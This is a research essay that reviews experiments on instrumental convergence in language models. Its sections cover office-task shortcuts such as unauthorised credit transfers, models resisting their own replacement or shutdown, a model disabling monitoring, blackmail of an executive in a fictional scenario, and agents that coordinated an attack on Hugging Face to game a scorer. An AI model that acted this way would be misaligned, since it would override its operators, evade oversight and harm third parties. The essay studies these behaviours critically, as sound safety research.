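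People also sometimes want to use up their options. On AXRP, Turner discussed a machine beside a conveyor belt carrying sushi towards a bin. He thought an agent comparing its actions with a policy of keeping its own power would tend to save the sushi, even if people wanted it gone. An agent that protects human power could similarly wrongly interfere when someone wants to sell a house or make a binding promise. Its designers would need to distinguish options people lose from options they choose to give up.

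## Tests on language models

Researchers wrote the reward functions for the gridworld agents in the previous section, but nobody can determine a large language model's goals by reading a reward function. Researchers therefore give the model a task, arrange the situation so that a means such as avoiding shutdown would help, and count how often the model uses it.

To test for instrumental convergence, researchers would have to change the final goal and keep the means the same. Suppose a model's server will shut down before the model finishes its job, and the model can cancel the shutdown. Researchers could give it ten different jobs in this same setup, such as translating a novel or sorting invoices. If the model cancels the shutdown in 20 per cent of runs whatever the job, the behaviour is common to many goals. If it always does so for two of the jobs and never for the other eight, the overall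 rate is still 20 per cent, but the cause is something about those two jobs. Researchers also need runs in which staying on would not help the model finish, because a model that cancels the shutdown just as often in those runs is not doing it to finish the job.

Tests like this are mainly evidence about the pursuit claim. Researchers build a situation in which a shortcut completes the task, so the realisation claim is true there by design. They then observe whether the model takes the shortcut.

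### Seven office tasks

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, had ten models do office work by typing commands into a simulated computer. Each of the seven tasks has an official procedure and a shortcut:

| Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|
| Get an internal ledger through an audit | Take funds from a restricted reserve |
| Keep cloud services running despite a budget shortfall | Move credits from another team without approval |
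| Submit a computing job before a deadline | Use an account with more privileges |
| Continue a software rollout during maintenance | Override the maintenance controls |
| Save a training run that cost controls will soon end | Interfere with the cost controls |
| Submit analyses before the computer shuts down for good | Interfere with the shutdown |
| Resolve support tickets and hand over to the next shift | Leave hidden notes for future sessions |

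The prompts never mention the shortcut. A model finds it by reading the policies, logs and tools on the computer. Each model attempted every task three times under each of eight sets of conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program then checked the files to see whether the model had finished the task and whether it had used the shortcut, so the main results do not depend on what the model wrote about its reasons.

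The models used the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for 57 of these (66.3 per cent), while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never used it. The three tasks about the budget, the rollout and the analyses account for 73 of the 86 (84.9 per cent).

The conditions also made a large difference. Each row below covers 210 runs. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report the first and last counts, and the others follow from the differences and total they give.

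| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: policy forbids the shortcut, official route works | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Policy is vague | 14 |
| Success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential wording | 3 |
| Policy permits the shortcut | 17 |
| Policy permits the shortcut, but it does not help | 1 |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, official route is blocked | 37 |

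The models used the shortcut in 17 runs when it was useful and in 1 when it was not, although the policy permitted it in both cases. This is the best evidence that they used it as a means to an end. Blocking the official route had the largest effect, but the models still did not use the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. In one run of the budget task with the official route blocked, the official measures left the team 500 credits short. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department could reconcile the transfer later.

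Of the 86 cases, 18 broke no rule because they come from the two conditions in which the policy permitted the shortcut. Without those conditions, the rate is 68 out of 1,260, still about 5 per cent. At least two cases also appear to be scoring errors. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three language models review the logs, and the review supported classifying 83 of the 86 cases as deliberate shortcuts. In 74 of those, the tested model had tried the official route first.

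A follow-up tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most cases. When the official route was blocked, they used the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck. These models seem to have used the shortcut mostly to bring the task to some acceptable end.

Each task has a different goal and a different shortcut, so the goal and the means change together. Grouping the shortcuts by type allows a rough comparison. In three tasks the shortcut is to take resources, but only one of these is among the three tasks with the most cases. In two the shortcut is to interfere with a shutdown or with cost controls, and only one of these is among the top three. The type of shortcut therefore predicts little by itself, although the tasks also differ in how easy the shortcut is to find and use.

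Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence does not by itself establish convergence across final goals. They cite Turner and colleagues, Krakovna and Kramar, and Tarsney as theoretical support for treating the question as well defined, but none of the eight conditions comes from a theorem. Comparing a useful shortcut with a useless one requires only the informal idea of an instrumental goal.

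### Judging one's own replacement

A model trained to deny any wish to survive might still act as if it had one. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, therefore tested whether models' judgements changed with their role. They gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios about whether to replace an AI system with another that scores up to five percentage points higher on average. Each model judged every scenario twice with the same scores, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. They counted a model as biased if it recommended keeping the old system when it was in that role, but recommended switching when it was the replacement.

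Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. The rates ran from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4. Biased models in the old system's role often cited switching costs that the scenario had not mentioned, but dismissed the same costs when in the new system's role. When models judged the scenarios as outsiders, their verdicts were closer to those they gave as the new system, so most of the inconsistency came from the old system resisting replacement.

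A model that always defers is perfectly consistent, so a low rate does not guarantee good judgement. In another test, which used real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including some with lower scores.

Instrumental convergence does not obviously predict this bias. The new system would do the same job slightly better, so an agent whose final goal was to get the job done would have a reason to let it take over. A model that resists may value its own survival as a final goal, or may be playing the role the prompt gave it. The instrumental explanation works only if the model expects its successor to have different goals. Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered the rate for Qwen3-30B-Instruct from 76.6 to 67.9 per cent, which fits that explanation. But a model playing a loyal employee might also object less to a successor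 from the same family.

Longer reasoning reduced the bias. The rate for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 69.8 to 37.9 per cent between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. If the models were working out that survival is useful, we might expect longer reasoning to increase the bias. However, reasoning may also help a model notice that it is in a test. Telling the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that this was an evaluation cut its rate from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent.

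Migliarini and colleagues say that Turner and colleagues validated instrumental convergence mathematically. But the theorems are about an agent choosing between its own possible futures, not between itself and a better successor with the same goal. The experiment by Migliarini and colleagues varies the model's role but not its final goal.

### Shutdown and conflicting instructions

Palisade Research, an independent research group, ran the best-known tests of resistance to shutdown. It gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow it, and in 7 of 100 when it had. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews these tests along with others by Anthropic and Apollo Research, and traces the idea behind them to Omohundro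 and Bostrom's informal argument.

Critics argued that the first figure is weak evidence of self-preservation. The model was told to solve the problems and also told that it would be switched off before it could, so it had to guess which its users cared about more. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues summarise a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, which indicated that ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording explained much of the behaviour. The drop from 79 runs to 7 after a single added instruction supports this explanation.

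Palisade then made the instructions clearer and told the models to prioritise complying with the shutdown over everything else. Resistance fell, according to Chin, but most models still showed some, and Grok 4 interfered about 90 per cent of the time. Ambiguous instructions don't explain that figure well. Palisade suggested that training on maths and coding teaches models to work around obstacles because it rewards them for correct answers. If so, a model could treat the shutdown like any other obstacle, such as a missing file, without having reasoned that survival would help it. Researchers could test this by replacing the shutdown with a different obstacle that would block just as much of the model's progress.

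The models in these runs were always solving maths problems, so the tests cannot show whether the same model would resist shutdown to achieve other goals. Apollo Research varied how strongly it instructed a model to pursue its goal. OpenAI's o1 tried to disable a monitoring system in about 5 per cent of tests when the goal was strongly worded, and in fewer than 1 per cent without that wording. Apollo described these as tests of what the model could do, not of what it would normally do.

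In some tests it is hard to identify any final goal beyond survival. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put two agents in a simulated world where they were running out of energy. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3 per cent of trials, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt called the situation a game. These percentages match five and one out of six trials. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, never attacked under either prompt. One agent said it needed energy to preserve its existence, but did not mention anything it hoped to do by existing. A survival instinct that served no further goal would differ from an instrumental goal.

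### Does reinforcement learning increase the behaviour?

If instrumental goals come from pursuing outcomes, we might expect them to become more common when developers train a model to achieve outcomes. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* using OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers had released copies saved at different stages of training. They ran 16 of these copies on InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deception. GPT-4o judged whether each reply contained reasoning of this kind.

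The first copy had learned only from examples of good answers, and 25.0 per cent of its replies showed the behaviour. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, the figure was 38.2 per cent. It reached 46.1 per cent early in the next stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, but fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. In a larger model with 32 billion parameters, the figure also fell, from 35.5 per cent at the start to 22.4 per cent after reinforcement learning.

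The fall is more reliable than the peak. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88 per cent of the final copy's replies but on only 55 per cent at the peak, close to the 50 per cent expected from coin tosses. The number of scenarios that changed is also small. Between the first copy and the last, 13 stopped producing the behaviour and 3 started. The researchers limited replies to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). If the model reasoned longer later in training, this limit could have cut off more of its answers and lowered the count.

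Alparslan and colleagues kept the scenarios fixed and varied the amount of training. Their results count against the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning always means more instrumental behaviour, but not against the instrumental convergence thesis, because the training never made evading shutdown useful for solving a maths problem. They also did not test Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability, since that would require swapping the rewards assigned to different outcomes.

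InstrumentalEval could support a better test because it covers six types of behaviour, with about 13 scenarios each on average. Someone could check whether a model behaves the same way under the different goals within a type. Alparslan and colleagues come closest to this by separating the 37 scenarios that serve some social good from the 39 that don't. They combined this feature with two others, whether the prompt used harmful language and whether it presented people as an obstacle. Together the three explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores.

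### Stories about machines

The most publicised test came from Anthropic in 2025. A model running a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Chin reports that Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies and that several, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair. In one version, the model's stated goal was to serve American interests, and it reasoned that it could not do so if it were decommissioned, which is almost exactly Omohundro's argument.

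But a model can write that argument without deriving it from its goal. Its training text includes many stories about machines that fight for survival, and probably essays explaining why they would. If it treats the scenario as another such story, it may produce the behaviour and the justification together.

Anthropic's researchers now favour a similar explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the behaviour largely to a gap in the safety training, after also considering whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded it or whether it had spread from training on other tasks. The safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so it did not prepare the model to act on its own with tools. In that unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what it had learned from text about how an AI behaves, probably including science fiction.

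The evidence for imitation comes mainly from two experiments. In the first, a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, even though the name does not affect which actions would serve the goal. The second experiment trained a model on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

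The second result supports the role of science fiction less strongly, since good stories might correct a fault that bad stories did not cause. A small set of conversations in which the model advised people about their ethical dilemmas also reduced the average rate of misbehaviour over three tests, from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent, even though the AI in them only gives advice. A general gap in the safety training would explain this at least as well as the influence of fiction would.

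Press coverage simplified the explanation. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) said that Anthropic attributed the behaviour primarily to internet text about evil AI. The technical post gives the gap in training as the main cause and science fiction as only the most likely origin of what the model fell back on. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the new stories put fictional AIs in the same kinds of scenarios as the test, which the post denies. It also reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero. Kutasov and colleagues note that Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, so their zeros are less informative. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

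Imitation and instrumental reasoning can operate together. Machines in stories usually resist shutdown for a reason, so a model that imitates them may also be more likely to resist when resistance is useful. To separate the two, researchers could rewrite a scenario to sound more or less like fiction while keeping the usefulness of each action the same. In *Instrumental Choices*, the tasks were dull office work, existential wording made no difference, and models almost stopped taking the shortcut when it was no longer useful. Imitation of dramatic fiction therefore seems a better explanation of the blackmail than of the budget transfers. If imitation is important, it is also a reason to doubt Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks at random among the training-compatible goals.

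### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran many agents on a hacking benchmark in which some tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, rather than trying to steal the answers. Agents with different hacking tasks sought the same information and access, but they all wanted a passing score, so the case does not show different final goals leading to the same means. Some agents also risked or gave up their own runs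 to get information for the group, so they did not consistently put their own survival first. The case shows that agents can pursue instrumental goals far beyond their assigned task, but it can't establish how often they do so or which part of their training was responsible, and the second question was outside the investigation's scope. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving, but we can't calculate a rate without knowing how many agents had the opportunity and behaved well.

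### What the theorems would have researchers vary

None of these benchmarks or shutdown tests changes the final goal while holding the means fixed, which would isolate the goal's effect. They also leave out most of the factors the theorems identify. No experiment varies how many options the model keeps open by staying on, or how far ahead it looks, and the tasks in *Instrumental Choices* are all short.

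One of Palisade's results comes closer. Chin reports that models resisted shutdown more when Palisade told them they would never run again. We would expect this if models cared about keeping options open, because a farsighted agent loses much POWER only through steps it cannot quickly reverse. But Russell's coffee robot would also resist a permanent shutdown more than a short one, and telling a model it will never run again makes the situation sound more like a story about death.

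A more direct test would let a model either end its session or continue to a menu of tasks and choose one. Researchers could offer one, three or nine tasks. If ending the session and each of the tasks were equally likely to be the model's favourite, the model would end the session in 1/2, 1/4 and 1/10 of cases respectively. Researchers could also vary how far ahead the model has to look by putting the menu one or twenty steps away.

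Researchers would first have to decide where the model's preferences come from. If the prompt ranks the outcomes and researchers shuffle the ranking between runs, a competent model will match these fractions by following instructions. That would show that it can pursue a goal, but not which goals it has. If the prompt gives no ranking, a general habit of being helpful might make the model continue however few options are available. Nine similar tasks might also count as one option for the model, as the dream states did in Thorstad's Dreamland. Researchers could check this by comparing nine versions of the same task with nine very different tasks.
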